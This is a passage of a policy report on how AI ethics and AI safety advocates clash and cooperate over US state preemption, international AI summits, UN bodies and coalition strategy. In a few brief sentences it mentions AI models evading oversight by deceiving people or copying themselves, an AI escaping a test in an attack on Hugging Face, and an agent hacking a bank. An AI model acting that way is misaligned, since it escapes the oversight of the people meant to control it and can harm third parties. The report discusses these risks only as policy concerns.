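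That demand protects civil-rights laws, because a true federal floor would leave Colorado and California free to regulate hiring software. But the signers also wrote that Congress should not give up strong state laws "in exchange for weaker federal standards". A senator could read this as being open to an exchange if the federal standards were strong enough. Encode signed the letter two months after encouraging the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, so at least one signer was willing to work on a bill with some preemption.

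### What civil-rights organisations wanted

Civil-rights advocates were making different demands at the same time. In August they warned that federal policy could stop states from regulating discriminatory AI (Brown, 2026, *Civil Rights Groups Warn AI Could Become the Next Front*). In September the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a large coalition of American rights organisations, published a collection of essays on technology. In one, Damon Hewitt argues that state law is "critical" to protecting civil rights. In another, Charlotte Burrows, former chair of the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, wants employers to test hiring tools on their own data, keep monitoring them and consult workers before adopting them (Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues, in *Our Tech, Our Future*).

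In the same week as the safety letter, nine civil-rights, housing and consumer organisations opposed a section of a cryptocurrency bill. The section would exempt financial firms from some laws while they tested AI, and the organisations feared this would increase discrimination in lending and housing. Only one of the nine, Common Cause, also signed the safety letter.

These demands do not conflict with those in the safety letter. A senator could vote for audits of frontier models and against exemptions for lenders, but could also satisfy everyone who signed the safety letter without doing anything about lending or hiring.

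### Election money and the next Congress

The AI industry's election spending gave the two groups a common opponent. In 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others put more than $100 million behind Leading the Future, a network meant to resist AI regulation, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62*. Greg Casar, who leads the Progressive Caucus in the House, wanted all Democrats to refuse such money (Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* (2026)).

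On 7 October 2026 Guardrails Action, which had signed the June letter, told candidates to commit to safety regulations or face "active, mobilized opposition", according to *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026). The same day Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that appears to be connected to Guardrails Action, began a campaign against industry-backed candidates of both parties in competitive districts, according to *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026).

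Some of the money on the other side also comes from an AI company. In February, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation and that Carson helped found. The money helps candidates who oppose broad preemption, but it also gives ethics advocates a reason to wonder whose priorities Congress will follow when it writes the details.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to keep differing but thinks a federal standard is now possible. On 19 November, two Democrats and a Republican published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which Sara Jacobs, one of the Democrats, called "a floor – not a ceiling" (Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A federal floor would meet the third demand of the September letter.

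Trump would still have to sign any such bill, unless two-thirds of each house voted to override him. He has wanted preemption since 2025 and could refuse to sign a bill without it. Democrats would then have to decide which state laws to give up, and the laws on frontier models would be the easiest to give up because the bill would replace them. Safety organisations could protect their allies by insisting that the bill expressly preserve state laws on discrimination, privacy and children. They would have to concede little for this if they asked before the bargaining began.

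## Did global summits and the United Nations bring the two agendas together?

State, national and EU laws reach only part of a worldwide industry, so both groups have also lobbied at international meetings. Governments have held four AI summits since 2023, and the United Nations now has a scientific panel and a forum for talks on AI. Catastrophic risk was the summits' main subject at first, but governments left it out of their 2025 text, and their 2026 text contained little that either group wanted. The UN has done more to bring the two agendas together, though neither it nor the summits have produced binding rules.

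### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 to plan "the safe development of frontier AI", according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit* reported that the organisers limited it to 100 guests because the venue was small. On the second day, leaders of ten countries and the EU met ten AI companies, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023).

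The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) covered both agendas, but not equally. The governments acknowledged ethics advocates' concerns by agreeing that bias, privacy and human rights needed attention. They also warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and their joint work plan dealt only with frontier AI, the focus of safety advocates.

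South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit, in May 2024, and gave it three themes: safety, innovation and inclusivity. The ministers' statement, reprinted with the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), describes extreme risks in more detail than any other summit text. Ministers worried about models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and about models that could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. Under inclusivity, they promised to share AI's benefits fairly and respect linguistic diversity. They did not mention bias or discrimination, so Seoul did less on those subjects than Bletchley had.

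France and India chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The summit's statement, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, is mostly about access to AI, human rights, work, energy and market concentration. Its signers praised the two earlier summits but did not mention catastrophic risk. China signed it. Business Standard (2025) reported that the United States and Britain refused to. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Britain's government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security.

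The New Delhi summit of February 2026 was the first in the Global South, according to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026). India emphasized development, which *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (The Week, 2026) sums up as "People, Planet and Progress". The United States, Britain, China and Russia all endorsed the declaration, and gave up very little by doing so. The new initiatives are voluntary, and neither human rights nor catastrophic risk appears in the version published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade (*AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*, 2026).

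| Summit | Theme | Who took part | Present harms in the text | Catastrophic risk in the text | Who refused to sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Safety of frontier AI | 28 countries, the EU, companies and a few other guests | Bias, privacy and human rights, without a plan | Misuse and loss of control, with a plan | Nobody who attended |
| Seoul, 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Leaders online; ministers and companies in person | Unequal benefits, privacy and the environment | Weapons, and models that evade oversight | No public refusal, but China is not among the signers |
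| Paris, 2025 | AI in the public interest | People from over 100 countries | Human rights, inequality, work, energy and market concentration | Nothing | United States and Britain |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Development and access | Heads of state, companies and large crowds | Unequal access, skills and energy use | Nothing | No major AI power |

### Two missed opportunities

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations told Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in a letter that his summit was "a missed opportunity". Connected by Data, which campaigns for public influence over data, coordinated the letter with Britain's Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group, and described it in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (2023). The signers included Amnesty International and international trade union confederations, according to National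 Technology News' *AI summit branded 'missed opportunity' by UK civil society orgs*.

The signers objected to both the guest list and the agenda. They wrote that the "communities and workers most affected by AI" had been marginalised while a few companies helped to shape the rules. UNI Global Union, a federation of service workers' unions, quoted their description of a "closed-door event" that focused on remote existential risks while millions of people were experiencing AI's harms "in the here and now". Amnesty International UK separately warned against "alarmist narratives".

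The AI Now Institute attended along with the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, so the guest list was a little broader than the letter suggests. But the declaration supports the letter's complaint about the agenda.

Fifteen months later, Dario Amodei of Anthropic used the same phrase about Paris, calling it a "missed opportunity" because governments had not treated the security risks of advanced AI urgently enough. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British security institute RUSI, similarly complained that the summit had "pivoted to boosterism" instead of facing the prospect of artificial general intelligence.

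The two complaints mirror each other, but the groups making them had different access to the summits. Many of the groups that protested before Bletchley were shut out of it. In Paris, safety advocates had lost control of the agenda but still had a place at the meeting. Anthropic, which had joined world leaders at Bletchley, was a guest in Paris too, and safety advocates had just held their own large conference in the city.

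The Seoul and New Delhi summits do not seem to have provoked protests on this scale. In New Delhi, safety advocates organised their own session, AI Safety Connect, whose speakers included the funder Jaan Tallinn and ministers from Singapore and Malaysia. The head of the Digital Empowerment Foundation, an Indian organisation, co-hosted it, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*.

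Both groups now want to change the summit series, but in opposite directions. In May 2026, the Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) asked the UN to avoid the "narrow focus" on AI safety at past summits. This fairly describes Bletchley, but governments had barely discussed catastrophic risk in their two most recent texts. In July, Yoshua Bengio and 13 co-authors proposed splitting the summits into two tracks, so that wider participation would not crowd out work on frontier models. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) also calls for a permanent secretariat, because each host now sets its own agenda.

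Two summit tracks would protect the safety agenda from a host with other interests. They would also be a clear case of compartmentalized coexistence. Governments and companies would probably discuss limits on frontier models in the smaller track, and the Bletchley protesters would have reason to ask who was admitted to it.

### One scientific report for both kinds of risk

The most durable result of Bletchley is the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of the evidence on general-purpose AI. The countries at Bletchley commissioned it, and Bengio chairs it. For the second edition, published on 3 February 2026, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated an adviser. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), more than 100 experts contributed and had full control of the content. Carina Prunkl, one of the lead writers, had argued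 in 2020 that sorting people into near-term and long-term camps was a mistake.

The report follows that advice by sorting risks according to how the harm comes about:

- **Malicious use** covers fraud and fake sexual images as well as cyberattacks and biological weapons.
- **Malfunctions** range from unreliable answers to loss of control.
- **Systemic risks** include effects on jobs and on people's ability to think and choose for themselves.

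The same category therefore includes a woman whose classmates make fake nude pictures of her and the victims of a possible engineered epidemic. In both cases a person uses a working system to do harm, and a government might respond with safeguards in the model and penalties for the user.

But the 2026 edition concentrates on "emerging risks" and covers fewer subjects. It drops the 2025 edition's separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Harms such as biased hiring software are harder to find in it, which gives ethics advocates a new reason to repeat the criticism that the report's view of safety is too narrow.

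The experts disagree about how likely loss of control is, and they leave open whether new jobs will replace those that AI destroys, which economists dispute. They describe the benefits of open models and the difficulty of withdrawing one, but do not decide whether developers should release them. They do not recommend policies or rank the risks. That restraint probably helps people with opposed views write together, but it does not settle the two groups' main dispute, which is over which risks deserve money and attention first.

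### The UN's panel and its forum

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, convened an advisory body on AI in 2023. Its 39 members included Abeba Birhane and Alondra Nelson from the ethics side and Tallinn from the safety side. The body's 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, recommended a scientific panel, regular talks between governments and a fund to help poorer countries, but not an agency with the power to inspect or license models.

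That September, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on technology in which they promised to create the panel and the talks. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve until February 2029, according to Minkara of the UN's Washington office.

The panel's leaders represent both agendas. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize-winning journalist who campaigns for press freedom and human rights. The United Nations' *Panel Members* also lists Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher who wrote a book on AI ethics; Sonia Livingstone, an expert on children's rights online; and researchers from Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. But the panel mixes the two subjects more than the two movements, since none of the biographies mentions AI Now, the Distributed AI Research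 Institute, Redwood Research or METR.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI must record scientific agreement and disagreement without prescribing policy, according to its *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes panel findings that would interest each group. The panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can do was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control those agents lagged. It also found links between chatbots' flattery and severe mental-health harm, and estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%.

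### Geneva, July 2026

The panel presented its findings at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. More than 3,000 people came, including delegations from 163 countries and members of over 1,000 other organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States sent an official from the White House science office but no senior politician.

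More than 1,500 written submissions had arrived beforehand. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only type of participant to put help with building AI capacity first, while most others put safety first. This suggests that the main division in Geneva was between governments and everyone else. However, the questionnaire's safety category was "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", which someone could choose because they feared either deepfakes or rogue agents.

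Digital-rights and development groups took part through five coalitions, which published their demands in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They wanted governments to treat sexual deepfakes as safety failures and to require checks on how a system affects women before anyone deploys it. They also listed uses of AI that governments should ban or suspend:

- mass surveillance using faces or other biometric data
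- social scoring
- manipulative design
- weapons that choose targets without meaningful human control
- systems that make it meaningfully easier to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons

These human-rights organisations ask for a ban that safety advocates want in the same sentence as bans on surveillance and social scoring. Their list resembles the one in the Global Call for AI Red Lines, but omits bans on systems that copy themselves or escape control.

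Concern about extreme risk came partly from the disarmament movement. On the Dialogue's opening day, the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, presented a proposed compact on extreme AI risks. The announced speakers included the head of the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies, the anti-landmine campaigner Jody Williams and the director of a campaign to abolish nuclear weapons, according to ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026). In the Dialogue itself, leaders including Ireland's president warned that companies were moving towards AI that improves itself, according to a participant's account in G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*.

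The chairs' summary was much vaguer. Its four areas of "emerging convergence", reproduced in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, are AI's promise and wider effects, the gap between rich and poor countries, human rights (especially children's), and the need to cooperate. None is a commitment, and none mentions frontier models.

In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) of Digital Futures Lab, a research organisation in India, make the sharpest criticism from the ethics side. They welcome the number of submissions from Asia and Africa, but object that participants rarely named the companies and governments responsible for particular harms. Domestic surveillance and warfare were largely missing, the latter because the General Assembly had limited the talks to non-military AI. Aneja and Gupta also question the assumption that poorer countries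 simply need more AI. They want the UN to stop reopening questions that researchers have already answered, and to use the existing evidence as the basis for compulsory disclosure and enforceable red lines.

Two people who led the Dialogue's work on safety suggested joining the agendas through a single UN safety baseline, grounded in human rights law and built from existing texts. They were Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science minister, and Rebecca Finlay, who runs the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and civil-society groups. Their joint article, *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), includes among these texts the promises on frontier safety that companies made in Seoul and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. Diplomats would still have to decide which parts of the texts became duties.

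By September, the two groups had begun to use similar language at the UN. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, wrote to governments and frontier AI companies that the world was "on the cusp of irreversible change", according to Jamaica Observer's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026). In 2023, a human rights official who said this might have seemed to be siding with AI safety advocates. Nine days after Türk's letter, Sam Altman warned at the UN that "We could lose control of the future to AI", Jamaica Gleaner's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported.

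### The Paris Call and the Bridgetown summit

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported a safety group's complaint that the text was weak, since it contains no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

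Outside testing and incident alerts could serve both groups, but the signers decide for themselves when testing is appropriate. By 23 November, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders as signatories. He also argued that companies should have to accept the principles before entering a market. That would give the text the legal force it lacks, but governments would have to pass laws to require it.

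Macron made this argument in a video message to a special summit on AI safety that Barbados and the UN held in Bridgetown that day. More than 250 people from governments, companies, AI safety bodies, universities and civil society attended, according to *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026).

At the summit, Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, and urged countries to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), he wanted the framework to include shared safety measures, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries that could not carry out the rules alone. The next day he told the Security Council that companies must answer for their systems as makers of aircraft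 and medicines do, Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported.

Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, joined the two agendas more concretely. An interviewer asked her whether an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off the company's models in an emergency. She said yes to both. Safety advocates typically worry about rogue agents, and ethics advocates about how much power a small country has over a foreign company. Her answer would address both concerns through a condition of sale.

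The day before, the UN panel had raised another shared problem in a brief on building capacity. The panel reported that AI models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. A safeguard that works in English may fail in a creole, so the people whom developers have neglected also get less protection from dangerous answers.

The summit's text, the Bridgetown Call to Action, is mainly a request for more investment in AI capacity in the Global South. According to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*, Finland's government said participants had also taken up an appeal by its president and Norway's prime minister to control frontier models.

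### What became of the promises

The texts have done little to bind anyone. In Seoul in May 2024, for example, ministers planned to work out the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contains none. In September 2026 Finlay and Bogantes Zamora were still calling for "agreed thresholds", and in November Guterres was asking for common baselines.

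At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies promised to set and publish risk thresholds, and not to release a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Several have since published frameworks with such thresholds, which is a concrete result for safety advocates, but each company sets its own limits and judges whether it has met them.

Ethics advocates have no equivalent. In Paris, governments and their partners announced a platform for public-interest AI, a network to study AI's effects on jobs and an observatory for its energy use. These projects may produce useful tools and evidence, but they do not require a company to stop discriminating or a police force to give up facial recognition. The binding international rules that cover both kinds of harm are in the EU AI Act, which applies only to business in Europe.

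International meetings have produced more shared evidence than shared duties. The summits led to the International AI Safety Report, and the UN now has its own scientific panel, though its remit lasts only three years. Governments accept such bodies more easily because a report does not oblige them to do anything.

Guterres's deadline will test whether they go further. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue it. The General Assembly has authorised only one more session of the Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, six months before the year ends.

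## Should the two groups form a single coalition?

AI ethics and AI safety advocates have worked together best on single demands, such as keeping federal law from preempting state AI laws. Some people want them to act as one coalition. Others want them to cooperate only on chosen policies, to stop thinking of themselves as two groups, or to stay apart. The case for cooperating on chosen policies is the strongest, although such agreements can break down when one side is offered a separate deal.

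### One coalition against the same companies

The argument for a single coalition is about power, and it has four steps:

1. A few companies decide which advanced AI systems to build and release, with little outside control.
2. This unchecked power causes today's harms and would cause any future catastrophe.
3. The same remedies therefore work against both: liability, competition law, public scrutiny, and limits on research into more powerful models.
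4. One large coalition is more likely to win these remedies than two small ones.

Part of the appeal of a single coalition is that its members don't have to agree on how capable AI will become. If the models are unreliable, companies are using hype to excuse the damage they do, and if the models will soon surpass people, the same companies are risking everyone's lives. In both cases, the public never agreed to the risk.

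Research on other movements gives the fourth step some support. In a study that Van Dyke and Amos cite, movements against free-market reforms in five Latin American countries were more successful where activists had formed broad coalitions. But a popular cause may be more likely both to attract allies and to succeed, so the coalitions may not explain all of the difference.

The second and third steps are weaker. Many of the harms ethics advocates study come from employers, landlords and police forces using fairly simple software. Stopping OpenAI from training a larger model would not help a woman when such software marks down her job application. The remedies can also conflict. Many safety advocates oppose publishing a model's weights, even though doing so takes some power away from the company that built it.

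The policies people support also depend on how dangerous they think AI is. Someone who expects moderate harm might support audits and fines but think a ban on research would harm society too much. Someone who expects extinction would accept that harm. A single coalition would have to choose between these positions as soon as it discussed a ban.

### Agreement without shared reasons

Stix and Maas propose something narrower than a single coalition, the incompletely theorized agreement, in which people support the same policy for different reasons. They think it suits cases where people are unlikely to resolve their underlying disagreement soon but share an urgent practical problem. They credit such agreements with making the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible.

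In 2021 they suggested four areas where the two groups could try it:

- norms for publishing research that others could misuse
- international rules on military AI
- protection of public debate from AI-generated disinformation
- limits on opaque systems that authorities could use to shape people's behaviour and values

In the last of these, an ethics advocate and a safety advocate could vote for the same limits for different reasons. The ethics advocate might object to surveillance that is already happening, while the safety advocate might fear that a future government could use such systems to make its values permanent.

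Stix and Maas also argue from history that experts influence policy more when they work together. In 2003 a public quarrel between two nanotechnology researchers, Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley, reduced their field to a caricature, and the field missed a chance to get politicians interested in developing the technology responsibly. Biologists and lawyers did better in 1975, when they met at Asilomar in California and set shared standards for work on recombinant DNA. Technical and social scientists who opposed missile defences also helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting them.

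The comparison with AI is imperfect because the experts in both successful cases faced a fairly narrow question about one technology, while AI includes both hiring software and agents that can hack a bank.

Stix and Maas mainly warn that these agreements can be brittle, because partners who never examine their reasons may not know where their agreement ends. The preemption fight confirmed this when the offer of federal safety standards gave only one side a reason to bargain.

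Partners may also agree on a principle too vague to require anyone to act, such as "developers should be responsible." Stix and Maas advise tying every agreement to a concrete policy, such as a certificate that requires specific safety tests. Partners who stop arguing too soon may also settle for one policy when more debate would have led them both to a better one.

These are good reasons to design agreements carefully, but not to avoid them. Partners could make an agreement less likely to break down by deciding beforehand what each will do if a legislator or company offers one of them a separate deal.

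### Many overlapping groups

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas argue in the full version of *Views on AI Aren't Binary* that talk of an alliance between two groups may itself deepen the division. They observe that people disagree about many separate questions, including whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether open models are dangerous and whether AI companies threaten democracy. Someone's answer to one question need not determine their answers to the others.

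Wynd Kaufmyn, an engineer and professor, is believed to be the first person jailed for protesting against AI development. In a statement from a San Francisco jail that Democracy Now! broadcast, she raised concerns of both groups, naming surveillance, job losses, suicides and a risk to all of humanity without ranking them.

The other premise is that sorting people into rival camps makes conflict worse. Each camp stereotypes the other, and people with mixed views are heard less. Bristow and colleagues point to climate change and COVID-19 as problems that became harder to deal with once opinion divided this way. They want more "surprising validators", people who say publicly that the other side is right about something. Margaret Mitchell acted as one when she signed the Not for Private Gain letter, which safety advocates had led.

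Bristow and colleagues also advise building institutions in which different teams handle different risks, collaborating across disciplines, testing disputed claims with evidence, and giving the public a say in how companies design AI. The first has a mixed record, because AI companies have had such teams but have often split them up.

Bristow and colleagues think one of the deepest disagreements between the groups is about rogue AI. Safety advocates generally expect that someone will eventually be able to build agents nobody can control, while ethics advocates consider the chance of this negligible in the foreseeable future. The ethics advocates' view has become harder to defend since the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, though an AI escaping a test is still far from one escaping all control.

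The groups also disagree about values, which experiments can't settle. Safety research mostly aims to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics research gives priority to those who already bear the heaviest burdens.

Fewer stereotypes would make conversation easier, but someone would still have to write a bill and decide which clauses to give up. This position therefore works better as a supplement to policy agreements than a replacement for them.

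### The ethics case for staying apart

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a set of voluntary safety standards. Two days later Timnit Gebru criticised the companies in an interview published by Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Company leaders market their products as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" instead of discussing how faulty and unreliable they are.
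2. This reputation helps them lobby to police themselves, so that they avoid being "liable through existing laws".
3. The result is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

She went further in a November podcast, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026). She said warnings of extinction carry a "coded message" that AI will bring utopia if the right people control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She connected the warnings to the companies' planned share sales and their hopes of defence contracts. If she is right, ethics advocates who join a campaign against extinction lend credibility to the companies they want to restrain.

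The voluntary standards support her view of the executives. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, accepts that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could well distract people from present harms. But it questions whether talk of extinction caused the surge of investment in AI, since ChatGPT may have caused the investment, which then made more people afraid. OpenAI's old non-disparagement agreements also restricted criticism over harms of every kind, which makes it less likely that the company wanted its staff to talk about extinction.

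Gebru's argument applies less well to safety campaigners than to executives. In September 2026, the main safety organisations asked the Senate for binding standards and compulsory audits, which are the opposite of self-regulation. OpenAI opposed the bill that safety advocates most wanted in 2024 and later subpoenaed Encode.

Her account of motives is also hard to test. She said in the podcast that companies had amplified their warnings because they were about to sell shares, and that they were now using those warnings as an excuse not to sell. If both choices are evidence of the same motive, it is unclear what evidence could count against her account.

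The two groups could more easily agree on Gebru's preferred remedy, enforcing existing law. California's attorney general did this when he sued OpenAI over the July attack. A safety advocate and someone who agrees with Gebru could both support that case, because an unreliable system can also be dangerous.

### The safety case for staying apart

Some safety advocates worry that a merger would dilute their concerns. A broad coalition tends to drop whatever its members find strange, and most people find the idea of AI taking over the world stranger than the idea of a biased hiring tool. Researchers might also stop voicing doubts that would offend their allies.

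So far, ethics advocates have conceded more than safety advocates in joint texts. The Pro-Human AI Declaration includes a prohibition on superintelligence but nothing on discrimination. Safety advocates are more likely to lose out in publicity. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group. A campaign that follows these findings will focus mainly on issues other than extinction, even if its written demands still include it.

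A more serious concern is that Republicans may reject limits on advanced AI, whatever the evidence, if those limits come to look like a progressive cause. Safety advocates would find that hard to overcome while Trump can veto federal laws. Ethics organisations need Republican votes for federal laws too, but many of their gains have come from cities and Democratic states.

### Distrusting the messenger, believing the danger

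Fight for the Future, a digital-rights group that campaigns against AI in surveillance and warfare, takes a position between Gebru's and the safety movement's. In September 2026, as the heads of AI companies were calling for a pause, its director, Evan Greer, responded in the group's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). "We can't really trust anything these self-interested billionaires say," she said, but she argued that people should believe their warnings that the technology is dangerous.

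Greer wanted strict regulation that would hold companies accountable for the harm they had already done and prevent more. The harms she had in mind included both people using AI to kill each other and swarms of AI agents doing immense damage. She wanted legislators to take advice from independent experts, civil society and the communities most affected, not from the companies.

This avoids a weakness in Gebru's argument, because a company's warning can be true even if its reason for giving it is selfish. It also lets ethics advocates work on extreme risks without endorsing any executive or philosophy. But Greer also wanted rules that do not undermine open models, so she and many safety advocates would probably still clash over whether anyone may publish the weights of a very dangerous model.

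### Is attention a fixed quantity?

People who complain that talk of extinction distracts from present harms assume that worrying more about one danger means worrying less about another. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this assumption in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about existential risks. Others read about immediate risks or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that their tone would be similar. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were or how much they would matter.

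| Study | Participants | How existential headlines changed ratings of immediate harms |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 Americans | AI seemed more capable of causing them, by 0.18 points on a five-point scale |
| May 2024 | 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons | Their impact seemed smaller by 0.42 points and their likelihood greater by 0.36, on ten-point scales; neither change was significant after correction for multiple tests |
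| June 2024 | 4,800 Americans | No significant change after the same correction |

The existential headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale in the first and third studies. But in the third study, participants in every group still thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

The drop in perceived impact in May is the only result that supports the distraction argument. Its corrected p-value was 0.051, just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05, and the larger June study did not reproduce it. A single set of headlines therefore does not seem to make people care less about present harms, although a small effect remains possible.

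Hoes cautiously told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the LessWrong forum, treats the study as showing that the distraction claim is simply untrue. This goes too far, because participants rated each risk separately and could give them all high scores, while a legislator with time for one bill or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose.

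*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, also notes that the experiments do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Institutions have a mixed record. The Bletchley summit's work plan left out present harms, as ethics advocates had feared, but California's governor signed laws on AI auditing and on children's chatbots on consecutive days.

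### A coalition without the safety organisations

In July 2025 more than 90 organisations launched the People's AI Action Plan to counter the plan that Trump was about to announce. According to the AI Now Institute, they wanted AI policy to deliver public well-being, shared prosperity, a sustainable future and security for all. They also wanted teachers, health workers, parents and affected communities to decide where to use AI, and to be able to rule out some kinds entirely.

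The members included Fight for the Future and all five prominent ethics organisations missing from the Pro-Human AI Declaration, among them AI Now and the Distributed AI Research Institute. The Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety, Encode, PauseAI and ControlAI did not join, although it is unclear whether anyone invited them.

Safety organisations could have agreed with much of the plan, including its call for outside accountability. But its supporters attacked the Trump administration directly, which would have made signing awkward for a group that was lobbying Republicans. The plan also left its members to work out concrete policies, so it was closer to the vague agreements Stix and Maas warn about than to a programme for legislators.

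The plan and the declaration drew on two broad coalitions with different centres. Public Citizen, the American Federation of Teachers and the Tech Justice Law Project belonged to both. None of the three is mainly a safety organisation, so the strongest links between the coalitions may be consumer groups, unions and lawyers.

### Who pays for allies on the right?

The Pro-Human AI Declaration's signers include Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. An organisation that wants to stop superintelligence can work with them without giving up anything central to its cause. Just Futures Law, an immigrant-rights group that joined the People's AI Action Plan, would risk much more, because Bannon is a prominent supporter of Trump's immigration policies. The group's members and partners might see the alliance as a betrayal.

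Some people in technology policy see the whole field as part of a larger political struggle. The researcher Nathalie Maréchal titled a recent article "Tech Policy Is on the Front Line of Fascism vs. Democracy". People who hold this view have reason to fear that a joint campaign would strengthen those they consider the greater danger.

But dislike of the right does not fully explain why some ethics advocates stay away, because some also object when a left-wing politician takes up existential risk. In May 2026 Maréchal was the guest on a podcast episode by Bender and Hanna (2026), *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, which criticized Senator Bernie Sanders for hosting a panel on AI's existential threat with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. The hosts described the panel as part of his "descent into doomerism".

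The organisers of these cross-party campaigns do not appear to have answered the objection about unequal burdens directly. They defend the campaigns on practical grounds, arguing that AI worries voters of both parties and that legislation needs votes from both. This is a good reason for some organisations to work with conservatives, but it does not require all of them to sign the same text. In 2025 opponents of preemption won even though they sent separate letters, which let each group choose whom it signed with.

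### What coalition research predicts

Van Dyke and Amos identify five influences on whether a coalition forms: social ties, organisational structure, shared ideas and identity, the political environment, and resources. They argue that these also affect how long a coalition lasts, as do the trust and commitment partners build by working together.

Coalitions depend heavily on brokers, people with contacts in several organisations. One study found that past collaborations and the connections of five activists explained which organisations joined Win Without War, a coalition against the invasion of Iraq. In Berlin, feminist organisations never joined a strike by day-care workers. They were busy with other issues, and nobody inside them had ties to the strikers and could argue the strikers' case.

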